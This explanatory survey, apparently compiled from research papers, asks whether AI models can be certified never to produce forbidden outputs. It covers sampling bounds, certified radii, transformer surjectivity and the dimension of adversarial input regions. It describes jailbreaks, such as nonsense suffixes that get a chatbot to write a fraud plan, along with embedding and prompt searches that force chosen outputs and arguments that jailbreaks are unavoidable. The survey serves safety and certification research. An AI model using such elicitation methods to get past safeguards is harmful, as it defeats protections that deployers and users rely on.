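# Can an output be certified as suppressed when the inputs that elicit it fill a large region?

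## What a guarantee of suppression says, and what makes an eliciting set large

Companies that deploy AI models usually want some outputs never to appear. For instance, a health service might want its medical chatbot never to give advice on tax fraud. Training the model to refuse such requests helps, but it doesn't prove that the model will always refuse. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* with a medical chatbot that refuses a plain request for help with tax fraud, then produces a five-point plan when the user adds a few nonsense characters. Testers can find such failures one at a time, but a proof that none exist, or that they are rarer than a stated rate, would give much stronger assurance. Researchers have tried to supply such proofs, first for image classifiers and later for language models.

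An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns a class such as "cat", with a confidence. A language model takes a prompt and returns probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). The system draws tokens from these probabilities one after another until the reply is complete, so the same prompt can produce different replies. The *forbidden output* is the output, or set of outputs, that the developer wants the model never to produce, and p(x) is the probability that the model produces it on input x. The *eliciting set* contains every input for which p(x) exceeds a stated threshold. For a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same image, p(x) is 0 or 1, and the eliciting set is the images that receive the forbidden class. A *certificate* is a proved statement that the forbidden output is absent, or rarer than a stated bound, for a stated set of inputs.

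Proving that an output is suppressed requires first defining the forbidden output, which is trivial for a class label but hard for "advice on tax fraud". Emde and colleagues leave meaningless strings of tokens out of the forbidden set because these pose no risk, even though they are not medical advice. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, define the set through an "oracle" that labels each reply harmful or harmless. The oracle can be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, also use an oracle and state that their guarantees hold relative to it. If the oracle labels fraud advice written as a short story harmless, the guarantee does not cover that advice.

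The inputs are even harder to specify. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that harmful behaviour has no natural specification in a discrete input space such as text. Nobody can list all the prompts that might elicit a fraud plan, so a certificate has to specify its inputs more crudely.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

There are four common ways to do that, and each gives a different claim about the chatbot:

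- A *global* claim covers every possible input: p(x) ≤ ε for all x. With ε = 0 it states outright absence.
- A *local* claim covers every input within some distance r of one given input. The largest r for which the proof goes through is the *certified radius*.
- A *distributional* claim covers inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution, say the questions patients sent last year. It bounds the *measure* of the eliciting set, meaning the probability that a random draw lands in it.
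- A *single-prompt* claim covers one fixed prompt and bounds p(x) there, over the randomness in how the model samples its replies.

Only the global claim is enough against an adversary who chooses the input, because it covers every input. If ε is above zero, the adversary can still try repeatedly, but the probability of at least one success in m attempts is at most mε. Emde and colleagues aim for this kind of guarantee, one output string at a time, and call it domain certification.

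A local claim holds against any attack inside the radius, including attacks not yet invented. An adversary can defeat it by going outside the radius or by starting from an input that nobody certified. Local certificates usually state that the model's answer stays the same, which is more than suppression requires. A chatbot may reword its refusal each time the user rewords the request and still never reveal the plan. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) draws this distinction for attacks that tamper with training data, and says that certifying that a given phrase does not appear can be more useful than certifying that the text does not change.

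The distributional claim fails against an adversary for a simpler reason: the adversary does not draw from the distribution. Last year's patients did not end their questions with nonsense characters, so prompts that do may have almost no measure under that distribution and still work every time. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives a lower bound on the damage when a filter is applied to outputs, by multiplying the share of uses that come from an adversary, the adversary's chance of getting a forbidden output past the filter, and the loss each time. If one use in 1,000 comes from an adversary who succeeds half the time, then at least one use in 2,000 does damage, however small the average error on ordinary traffic.

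An adversary can get around a single-prompt claim by using another prompt. This claim is easy to mistake for the distributional one, since both are about rare events. Suppose one chatbot always reveals the fraud plan on one prompt in a million and never on the rest, while another reveals it in one reply out of a million on every prompt. Their average failure rates are identical, but anyone who finds the first chatbot's bad prompt can get the plan every time, whereas someone using the second would need about a million tries on average. Nazeri and colleagues therefore separate the randomness in the choice of prompt from the randomness in the model's sampling, and note that earlier estimates of rare harmful outputs dealt only with the choice of prompt.

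Amer and colleagues conclude that inspecting outputs cannot exactly enforce a rule of the form "never output X" when X is defined by its meaning or effect. They recommend specifying instead how often the system may fail, in what kind of use and against what kind of attacker. That seems right for most deployed systems, but the requirement then no longer includes "never", so a buyer who reads "certified" should ask what claim was certified instead.

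### What a run of clean trials proves

The distributional and single-prompt claims have one great convenience: a developer can support them by sampling alone, with no knowledge of the model's insides. Suppose n independent trials produce no forbidden output. If the true failure rate were q, a clean run would have probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Fix a small number α, such as 0.05, and rule out every q for which this probability falls below α. The largest rate left standing is

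1 − α^(1/n), which is about ln(1/α)/n when n is large.

With α = 0.05, the logarithm is almost exactly 3, so n clean trials give an upper limit of about 3/n at 95% confidence. Getting the limit below 0.001 takes 2,995 clean trials. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026) prove the bound in this one-sided form in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*.

The formula is the zero-failure case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard method for turning a count of failures into bounds on a failure rate. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided version, which replaces α by α/2 and raises the required number of trials from 2,995 to 3,688. They also show that a bound obtained at one sampling temperature does not carry over to another (temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens). Using the same model and prompt, at the 99% level, they saw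 no harmful replies at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0.

The trials must be independent, and the tester must fix their number in advance. The formula does not apply as it stands if the tester keeps sampling until the results look good, or patches the model after a failure and counts only later trials. If each trial draws a fresh prompt and one reply, the formula bounds the average of p(x) over prompts, not the size of the eliciting set. An average of at most 0.001 still allows 1% of prompts to produce the forbidden output a tenth of the time.

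Failure-free trials cannot practically establish very small rates. Emde and colleagues imagine a chatbot that handles 10 requests a second, or about 315 million a year, and whose owner can tolerate one failure a year. They put the required bound at around 10⁻⁹. Supporting that bound at 95% confidence takes about 3 billion trials without a failure, equal to nine and a half years of the chatbot's traffic.

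### Distance between inputs

Local claims need a notion of distance. An image is a list of D numbers, usually scaled between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so D is 3,072. The *L2 distance* between two images is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences. The *L-infinity distance* is the largest difference in any single value.

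*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses the most common limit for CIFAR-10, an L-infinity distance of 8/255. Each of an image's 3,072 values may change by up to eight steps on a scale of 256, a change people often cannot see. Changing every value by the full eight steps moves the image 1.74 in L2 distance. Two images of random noise are about 22.6 apart, since their expected squared distance is 3,072/6.

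For text, the simplest measure is *substitution distance*, which *CluCERT* (2025) defines as the number of tokens that differ between two sequences. *Edit distance* also counts insertions and deletions. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) counts these edits in characters, and *AdaptDel* (2025) works with whichever edits the certificate is meant to cover. In the chatbot example, the nonsense characters at the end of the fraud request are an insertion, so a certificate that covers only substitutions does not apply to them.

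Distance also means less in text than in images. Kezins and colleagues observe that small balls around an input, which certificates usually cover in other domains, have no semantic meaning in text. Inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a faithful paraphrase may change nearly every word. A local certificate for text can therefore be sound but cover misspellings and stray characters much better than rewordings of the same request.

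### Three senses of "large"

The difficulty of suppressing an output depends on the size of its eliciting set, but "size" can mean at least three things. The first is measure, which depends on a distribution. Cat photographs make up a tenth of CIFAR-10 but have almost no measure under a distribution of random-noise images.

Dimension is another measure of a set's size. A line has dimension 1 and a plane has dimension 2, and the ordinary definition for a general set uses the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) notes that moving a single point slightly can change this number. The paper instead uses *effective dimension*, which accounts for how far the set extends in each direction and changes little when a point moves slightly. The higher a set's dimension, the less freedom an attacker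 needs to reach it. Two flat spaces in general position meet if their dimensions add up to at least D, so one of dimension D − 1 meets almost every straight line. Fort and colleagues estimated that each CIFAR-10 class region of an ordinary classifier (the "perceptual manifold" in later work by Salvatore and colleagues) has more than 3,000 effective dimensions out of 3,072.

Finally, closeness is the distance from a typical input to the nearest member of the set. This measure matters most to an attacker who can change an input only slightly.

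A toy input space shows that the three can differ. Its D = 3,072 coordinates are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. We write Φ(t) for the probability that one such draw is at most t, so Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(−2.33) is about 0.01 and Φ(−6) is about 10⁻⁹. A *hyperplane* is a flat surface of dimension D − 1, and a *half-space* is everything on one side of it. A half-space that begins at distance d from the centre has measure Φ(−d), because whether a point falls inside depends only on its coordinate perpendicular to the boundary.

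| Eliciting set | Measure | Dimension | Median distance from a random input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperplane through the centre | 0 | 3,071 | 0.67 |
| Half-space beginning 6 units from the centre | about 10⁻⁹ | 3,072 | 6 |
| Ball of radius 5 around the centre | below 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰ | 3,072 (effective: about 25) | about 50 |
| Parallel slabs a billionth of a unit thick, one unit apart | about 10⁻⁹ | 3,072 | 0.25 |

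Two random inputs in this space lie about 78 units apart. Random sampling would never hit the hyperplane, yet nearly every input is very close to it. The far half-space is six units away, which is a short distance compared with 78, and it extends in every direction, but billions of random trials might still miss it. The ball is the case where ordinary dimension is misleading. It extends a little way in every direction, but from a typical input it looks like a small spot, so its effective dimension is low.

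The same arithmetic applies to noise around a real image. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, consider a classifier with a flat boundary. It misclassifies 1% of the copies of a CIFAR-10 image made by adding normal noise of standard deviation 0.1 to each value. The nearest error is then 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, from the clean image. A typical noisy copy lies 5.54 away, more than twenty times as far.

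The slabs in the table have the same measure as the half-space, but a typical input is 24 times closer to them because they are *dispersed*, meaning scattered through the whole space in small pieces instead of gathered in one block at its edge. Dispersal doesn't change the chance that a random input hits the set, but it shortens the distance an attacker has to travel. How dispersed a set is can also distort estimates of its size that are based on searching for it. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) describes a classifier that fails on every change that brightens the bottom left pixel, which is half of the permitted space. A search from a random direction succeeds immediately half the time but has far to go from many of the other directions, so the average effort badly understates the size of the set.

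Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, suggested an extreme form of dispersal for adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Such inputs may have extremely low probability but be dense, like the rational numbers among the real numbers, so that one lies next to virtually every test case. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrated this with a classifier on the real line that errs on every rational number and no others. It makes no errors on randomly drawn numbers, though each has an error arbitrarily close to it. They then asked why training would ever produce such a strange decision rule. Ford and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it does. In two-dimensional slices through image space, the errors they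 found by adding random noise and those they found by deliberate attack lay in the same connected region, which looked much like a half-space.

In text, though, even a simple rule can produce a dispersed eliciting set. Suppose a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives the forbidden output whenever one particular token appears anywhere in a 100-token prompt. Only about 0.2% of random prompts contain that token, but any prompt can be made to contain it by substituting at most one token.

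## Whether the eliciting set can be empty

The strongest global claim is that p(x) = 0 for every input, which holds only if the eliciting set is empty. Whether it can be empty depends on what a user may supply as input and on how the system turns the model's scores into text. A user who can feed arbitrary numbers into the network can get any output from many standard designs. If the user can only type and the model always picks the most likely token, the user cannot elicit most long strings, though nobody knows how to list the ones they can. If the system draws tokens at random, every prompt can produce every string, though often with a tiny probability.

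### Networks that reach every output

A function is *surjective* if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, asked which standard network designs have this property. Their main case is the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer turns each token into an *embedding*, a list of d numbers, and passes the embeddings through a stack of blocks. In most recent models, each part of a block normalizes its input, computes something from the result and adds the original input back on:

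g(x) = x + f(LN(x)).

Here f is the trained computation and LN is *layer normalization*, which shifts and rescales the d numbers to a standard size, then applies a learned scale γ and a learned shift β. Engineers call this arrangement pre-layer normalization. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that if f is continuous, g reaches every point of d-dimensional space. The proof is short:

1. However large x is, the length of LN(x) is at most √d‖γ‖ + ‖β‖. A continuous function on a closed, bounded region is itself bounded, so the length of f(LN(x)) never exceeds some number M.
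2. Pick any target y and define F(x) = y − f(LN(x)). The length of F(x) is at most ‖y‖ + M, so F maps the ball of radius ‖y‖ + M + 1 into itself.
3. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that every continuous map from a solid ball into itself leaves at least one point in place. So there is a point x* with x* = y − f(LN(x*)).
4. Moving the last term to the other side gives g(x*) = y.

The function x + 5 sin x is a one-dimensional example. The sine term moves the value by at most 5, while x runs from minus infinity to infinity, so the function takes every real value.

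The only property of f that the proof uses is continuity, so safety training, which changes only f and the learned scale and shift, cannot affect the conclusion. The proof also works for other normalizers with continuous, bounded output, and for whole sequences of embeddings. A stack of surjective blocks is also surjective, since one can work backwards from the target one block at a time.

The theorem requires every point in d-dimensional space to be an allowed input. Step 3 places x* within distance M of the target, but doesn't guarantee that x* is an input the system would normally receive. For instance, if the inputs are pixel values between 0 and 1, x* may not be a valid picture.

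Some components are not surjective on their own. An attention layer outputs weighted averages of transformed input vectors from different positions in the sequence. For some parameter settings, the weight on a large input vector a shrinks like exp(−c‖a‖²) while the transformed vector grows only in proportion to ‖a‖, so making the input larger does not make the output large. A two-layer perceptron takes weighted sums, replaces negative results with zero and takes weighted sums again. If all the second-layer weights for one output number are positive, that number cannot fall below its constant term. Jiang and Haghtalab show that such settings have positive measure, so they are not negligible exceptions. But a transformer uses both components in the form x + f(LN(x)), where f is the component and LN is layer normalization, and the resulting map is surjective.

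### From vectors to words

Even if inputs can produce any final vector b, they may not be able to make every token almost certain. A language model scores each token i by the inner product of b with a stored vector hᵢ. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that if hᵢ·hᵢ is larger than hᵢ·hⱼ for every other token j, then setting b to a large multiple of hᵢ makes token i almost certain. Many models, including GPT-2, normalize b once more before scoring, which caps the scores and stops the probability from getting arbitrarily close to 1.

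A system that always picks the highest-scoring token may also be unable to output a particular token, whatever the input. This happens if the token's stored vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, because its score is then the same average of their scores and can never be strictly the highest. The eliciting set for that token is empty. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) calls such tokens "unargmaxable". Checks of public language and translation models found them in only 13 translation models, and all of them were noisy, infrequent tokens. A model that can't output a token can usually still express its meaning with other tokens.

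Jiang and Haghtalab tested their theory on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They chose 20 sentences from *New York Times* articles published in 2025, which GPT-2 could not have seen in training, and 25 strings of between 2 and 50 random words. Using a numerical search, they found embeddings that produced each of the 45, taking about ten seconds per token. They conclude that a model's ability to output a sentence is weak evidence that the sentence was in its training data, at least when the inputs are unusual.

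That experiment read one output token from each input position. In normal use, the model produces one token, appends it to the input and then computes the next. Jiang and Haghtalab show that surjectivity fails for a version of this loop that feeds back the output vector instead of a token. Each block moves a vector by a bounded amount, so the whole network moves it by at most some constant C. The second output starts from the first, so no input can produce two consecutive outputs more than C apart.

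This gives little protection, because many different final vectors lead to the same token. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) reports how much text an optimizer can extract by choosing vectors while the model's weights stay fixed. With trainable vectors at every layer, Llama 3 models of 3 and 8 billion parameters reproduced up to 8,000 tokens without error, and at 16,000 the hardware ran out of memory. The limit for the 1-billion-parameter model was about 4,096 tokens, roughly ten times its limit with trainable vectors only at the input.

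### Images and robots

The same theorem applies to many image generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and repeatedly adds a computed correction to it. If the steps are deterministic and each correction is computed from a normalized input, each step has the form x + f(LN(x)). Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that every image can be produced from some starting noise. This matters most if an attacker can choose the noise. When the system draws the noise itself, the noise that produces a forbidden image may be so unusual that it is practically never drawn.

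Jiang and Haghtalab also prove that, for almost any sequence of actions, some sequence of observations makes a transformer that controls a walking humanoid robot produce it. They choose the observations one at a time, each to force the next action. This theorem also allows any vectors as observations, whereas real sensors have limited ranges and the laws of physics link one reading to the next. They still consider robots a more serious case than text, because a robot movement can do damage even if the attacker already knows what it will be. An attacker who makes a chatbot output a given text has to know the text already and so learns little from it, although forcing part of a reply may bring out the rest.

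### Prompts made of tokens

Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their theorems do not directly apply to typed prompts. A model with a vocabulary of V = 50,000 tokens has only 50,000 embeddings for each position, and there is no reason for x* to be one of them.

*Greedy decoding* always picks the most likely token, so each prompt gives exactly one reply. If the vocabulary has V tokens, the Vⁿ prompts of n tokens can produce at most Vⁿ different replies. There are Vᵐ strings of m tokens, so when m is larger than n, these prompts can produce at most a fraction Vⁿ⁻ᵐ of them. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, prompts of 100 tokens can produce at most about one in 50,000 of the strings with 101 tokens, and about one in 10⁴⁷ of those with 110. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) proves a general form of this bound, in which the number of reachable outputs cannot exceed the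 number of input sequences.

The same count explains why free embeddings are so much more powerful than tokens. A token carries about 15.6 bits of information, while an embedding of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each carries 32,768 bits, as much as about 2,100 tokens.

The counting argument proves that most long strings have empty eliciting sets, but it does not identify which ones. Nearly all strings of 110 tokens are gibberish, so every readable fraud plan could be among the few that some prompt can elicit. The argument also fails when the prompt can be longer than the reply, because the prompt can then contain the whole reply for the model to copy. And a developer who wants to suppress fraud advice has to suppress every wording of it, because an adversary needs only one.

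Experiments suggest that some prompt can make a model output almost any single token. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) searched for short additions to Wikipedia passages that would make the model output a chosen next token. Additions of at most ten tokens elicited the passage's true next token more than 97% of the time. The search also found prompts that elicited some of the tokens the model had rated among the least likely, so a low probability on ordinary prompts does not show that an output's eliciting set is empty.

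Cheng and colleagues estimate reachable outputs by sampling prompts and recording the outputs. With 100 output categories, 149 samples are enough to find, with 95% confidence, every category that occurs at least 5% of the time. If a target never appears in the samples, they call it unreachable with 95% confidence. But their theorem supports only the claim that the target occurs less than 5% of the time under the prompt distribution they sampled from.

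A developer could instead try to prove directly that no prompt works. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, show that this is hard in general. They consider whether a given transformer has a prompt, no longer than some fixed polynomial in the length of the answer, that makes it give a chosen answer to a question. Deciding this is NP-complete, even for one question and greedy decoding, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which is an open question.

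Anyone who finds a prompt that elicits the output can prove it by running the model on that prompt. A certificate of suppression must rule out every prompt, and short proofs of this cannot exist in every case unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which is an open question.

Yu and colleagues prove hardness by building a special transformer for each instance of a logic puzzle, so a particular trained model may be much easier to analyse or to attack. Jiang and Haghtalab note that worst-case hardness does not guarantee safety, because an attacker needs to succeed only on some harmful outputs.

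### Replies drawn at random

Most chatbots sample their replies. A *softmax* converts the scores s₁, …, s_V into probabilities, giving token i the probability exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). The exponential of a finite score is always positive, so every token has some chance of coming next. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, including that of the marker that ends the reply, so it is also positive. Every finite string is therefore a possible reply to every prompt. If the threshold for the eliciting set is zero, the set contains all prompts.

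The probability may be so small that no user will ever see the string. Suppose the highest and lowest scores never differ by more than 30. Each token then has a probability of at least about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, and a string of 100 tokens has a probability of at least about 10⁻¹⁷⁷³. But a prompt that favours the string could make it likely. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) therefore distinguishes whether a model can reach a sentence at all from whether some prompt makes the sentence nearly certain. A well-trained model can reach any meaningful sentence with non-zero probability, but the existence of such a prompt has to be established separately.

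The guarantee therefore has to be "with probability at most ε" instead of "never", unless the system masks tokens by setting their probability to zero before it samples. Many systems drop the least likely tokens at each step, which can make a string impossible for one prompt. But the same tokens may rank high enough to be kept under another prompt, so the developer still has to show that no such prompt exists.

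A bound on each string separately may also be insufficient. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of 100 tokens, and a fraud plan can be worded in a great many ways. Each wording could be very unlikely even if their total probability is substantial.

### An argument from volume

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) go further and argue that some prompt will make harmful replies likely enough to matter. They fix a harmful topic and list the n replies that the model might give. The probabilities of these replies to a given prompt form a point in the *probability simplex*, the set of lists of n non-negative numbers that add up to 1. They count a point as harmful if the k harmful replies have a total probability of at least t. An adversary who finds a prompt that produces such a point needs about 1/t attempts, or fewer, to get a harmful reply.

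If k/n is larger than t, nearly the whole simplex is harmful. Su and colleagues show that the harmful share of its volume equals the chance of at most k − 1 successes in n − 1 independent trials that each succeed with probability t. For large n this is approximately Φ(a), where

a = (k − 1 − (n − 1)t) / √((n − 1)t(1 − t)).

Suppose 20 of 1,001 possible replies (about 2%) are harmful and the threshold is 1%. The expected number of successes is then 10, and the chance of at most 19 is above 99%, so more than 99% of the simplex is harmful.

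The theorem's two main assumptions are that safety training leaves the harmful replies possible and that the adversary can shift the model's output distribution by some distance δ towards the harmful region. A common form of safety training gives good reason to accept the first. It rewards good replies and penalizes departures from a reference model. Its ideal solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. With finite rewards, no reply that was possible before training becomes impossible.

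The adversary then succeeds with probability at least

1 − γₛ(1 − Φ(a + δ√(n − 1))).

The number γₛ measures how tightly training concentrates models in the part of the simplex that the adversary cannot turn harmful. It is the highest density of trained models there, divided by the density they would have if spread evenly over the simplex.

Su and colleagues title the result "Jailbreak is unavoidable" (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around safety training), but the formula does not establish this for any particular model, because its probability is over the models that training might produce. If training always produced a model in the safe part, γₛ would be at least 1 divided by the volume of that part, and the lower bound would be zero or negative. The theorem is therefore compatible with training that always works, and Su and colleagues state that it requires models not to be concentrated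 in an extremely safe area. Whether models are concentrated there is an empirical question, and the theorem does not give a value of γₛ for a real model. It also assumes the shift δ instead of deriving it from how real models respond to prompts.

Su and colleagues used their analysis to change the training method. For harmful prompts, they compared the model with a reference that was given a safer version of the prompt. On HarmBench, a standard set of tests, the change reduced the average success rate of attacks from 42% to 37%.

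## Measuring how much of the input space elicits an output

A developer may know that some inputs elicit an output without knowing how hard those inputs are to reach. Nobody can list all the images that a classifier calls a cat or compute their exact volume in 3,072 dimensions, so researchers have estimated the set's dimension instead. The estimates are very high, but they depend heavily on how close the set is to the measurement's starting point. Closeness also limits certificates, because a certified radius can never exceed the distance to the nearest input that elicits the forbidden output.

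### Counting directions around one image

The first estimates described the adversarial examples near a single image. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) searched for as many perpendicular directions as possible in which a short step changes a classifier's answer. The experiments used MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and allowed steps of up to 5 in L2 distance. For one simple network, they found 44 such directions per image on average, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. About 25 of the 44 also fooled a second network. Random steps of length 5 within the space spanned by these directions fooled the first network 99% of the time. A convolutional network, the type more often used for images, had 15 directions, about two of which also fooled a second network.

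The method uses a bound on how many perpendicular directions can align with a given vector. Let g be the direction in which the classifier's error grows fastest. If k perpendicular directions each have a cosine of at least α with g, then k is at most 1/α², because the squares of the cosines cannot add up to more than 1. If the class boundary is flat and lies at distance δ, a step of length ε crosses it when the step's cosine with g is at least δ/ε. So at most (ε/δ)² perpendicular directions cross the boundary. With ε = 5 and δ = 0.75, the maximum is 44. Halving the distance to the boundary quadruples the bound without changing the boundary's dimension.

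In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) instead measured how quickly the number of data points around an input grows with distance. The volume of a ball of radius r in m dimensions grows like rᵐ, so this growth rate can be used to define a dimension. If F(r) is the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of the input, the *local intrinsic dimensionality* is the limit of rF′(r)/F(r) as r shrinks to zero. They estimated it from the distances to the input's nearest neighbours in each layer of the network. Adversarial examples scored higher than ordinary images for five kinds of attack, and a detector based on the score outperformed several earlier ones.

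The result was fragile. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, trained such detectors on the same attack they were tested on. On CIFAR-10, the detectors caught 89% of the examples from one attack but only 43% from another. Detection of the first attack also fell to 43% when the attacker aimed for more confident errors. When the attacker built the examples on a different network, detection never exceeded 24%. The score also has limited bearing on suppression, because it is computed from neighbours that are ordinary data and so describes how the data lie around an input, not how far the eliciting set extends.

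### Searching random slices

Fort and colleagues devised a way to measure a class region across the whole input space. It builds on the dimension count for flat spaces, which generally meet once their dimensions add up to D. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a target class and a starting image X₀ from the training set that belongs to another class.
2. Draw d random perpendicular directions. Together with X₀, these define a flat slice through input space.
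3. Search the slice by gradient descent for an image to which the network gives a high probability of the target class, changing only the d coordinates within the slice.
4. Repeat this ten times for each d, with new directions and starting images. Fit a curve to the results and read off d*, the slice dimension at which the target class reaches 50% probability.
5. Take D − d* as the effective dimension of the class region.

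For a CIFAR-10 network with more than 90% accuracy, every d* was below 72, from which Fort and colleagues inferred dimensions above 3,000. Someone who can adjust a few dozen random mixtures of pixels can therefore usually get the network to assign a picture to any of the ten classes. Retraining the network from a new random start gave nearly the same values of d*. Slices in which each direction changed a single pixel needed somewhat more dimensions.

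The simple dimension count does not strictly apply to class regions because they are not flat, but *Gordon's escape theorem* extends it to sets of any shape. The directions from X₀ to the members of a set form a set S of points on a sphere of radius 1. The *Gaussian width* w is the average, over random vectors g with independent standard normal coordinates, of the largest inner product between g and any point of S. If the original set extends in many directions, S has a point well aligned with almost any g, so w is large. Since w² is about D for the whole sphere and about n for a flat space of dimension n through X₀, Fort and colleagues use w² as the effective dimension of any set.

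Bandeira, Mixon and Recht (2014), in *Compressive Classification and the Rare Eclipse Problem*, give a clean form of the theorem. If w is less than λ, a random slice of dimension d misses the set with probability at least

1 − exp(−(λ − w)²/2), where λ is about √(D − d).

A random slice of d dimensions will almost certainly miss a set whose effective dimension, w², is well below D − d, so if random slices keep hitting the set, w² cannot be far below D − d. For example, if D is 3,072 and slices of 72 dimensions hit at least half the time, the theorem guarantees that w² is at least about 2,870. This is slightly less than D − d = 3,000, but still most of the space. A successful search proves that the slice hits the set, but a failed search may have missed an intersection, so a poor search makes the estimate too low.

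The effective dimension depends on where X₀ is, and even a small region can have a large one if X₀ is close enough. Bandeira and colleagues' results imply that a ball of radius r whose centre is at distance L from X₀ has w² of about D(r/L)². The ball of radius 5 in the earlier table has an effective dimension of about 25 because a typical input is about 55 units from its centre. At 10 units, the effective dimension would be about 770, and at 5.5 units about 2,540.

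Distance also matters in the search, because the procedure doesn't limit how far the search can move within a slice. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) attacked image classifiers inside random subspaces with a maximum L2 change of ε. The success rate depended almost entirely on ε√(d/D), where d is the dimension of the subspace and D is the total number of input dimensions. An attacker confined to 72 of 3,072 dimensions would therefore need to move about 6.5 times as far as one who can use them all to succeed as often. Fort and colleagues show that a search can reach every class using a few dozen directions, but they don't show that it can do so with a small change.

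The slice method must also tolerate some misses. In *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026) study a strict version of the method for sets of network weights. They define a set's codimension as the smallest d for which a random d-dimensional plane hits the set with probability 1. In ordinary three-dimensional space, an infinite flat sheet then has codimension 1, but the surface of a ball has codimension 3, because a random line or plane can miss it. Every bounded set likewise has the maximum codimension, and so dimension zero. Valid images form a bounded cube, so this definition would assign dimension zero to every eliciting set of valid images. Araya and colleagues suggest accepting a hit rate slightly below 1 or thickening the set a little. Any practical estimate, including Fort and colleagues' 3,000, therefore depends on the chosen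 tolerance and starting points as well as on the set itself.

### Sampling a class region

Salvatore and colleagues instead collected many members of a class's eliciting set and measured how widely they spread. Each sample starts as an image whose pixel values are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Gradient ascent then raises the probability of the chosen class, clipping pixel values to that range, until the probability passes 0.9. The researchers repeated this up to a million times for each CIFAR-10 class and estimated the set's dimension in two ways.

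The *participation ratio* uses the variances λ₁, …, λ_D of the samples along their principal directions:

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

If n directions have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is n. A few extra directions with tiny variance barely change it.

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced the *two-nearest-neighbour estimate*, which estimates dimension using only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. For points spread evenly over n dimensions, the share with r₂/r₁ above t is t⁻ⁿ, so a high dimension makes the two distances nearly equal. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with n. Salvatore and colleagues treat their estimates as lower bounds because the values were still rising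 at a million samples.

They applied the same estimators to natural images. ImageNet is a large set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and CLIP is a network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text.

| Network and task | Input dimensions | PR, eliciting set | PR, natural images | Two-neighbour, eliciting set | Two-neighbour, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
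| CLIP, small images, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
| Ordinary ImageNet classifier | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | – | – |

For CLIP, Salvatore and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.6 between image and text. Natural photographs typically reach only about 0.3 with a vague caption, and noise reaches about 0.25. As a control, they used the text "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg", whose eliciting set had about the same dimension as that of "a photo of a bedroom". The samples for both looked like noise.

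Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between networks and people "exponential misalignment". If each dimension had ten distinguishable positions, a 20-dimensional set would contain 10²⁰ distinguishable images and a 3,060-dimensional set would contain 10³⁰⁶⁰. Almost all the images the network confidently classifies as cats would then be ones that no person would call a cat.

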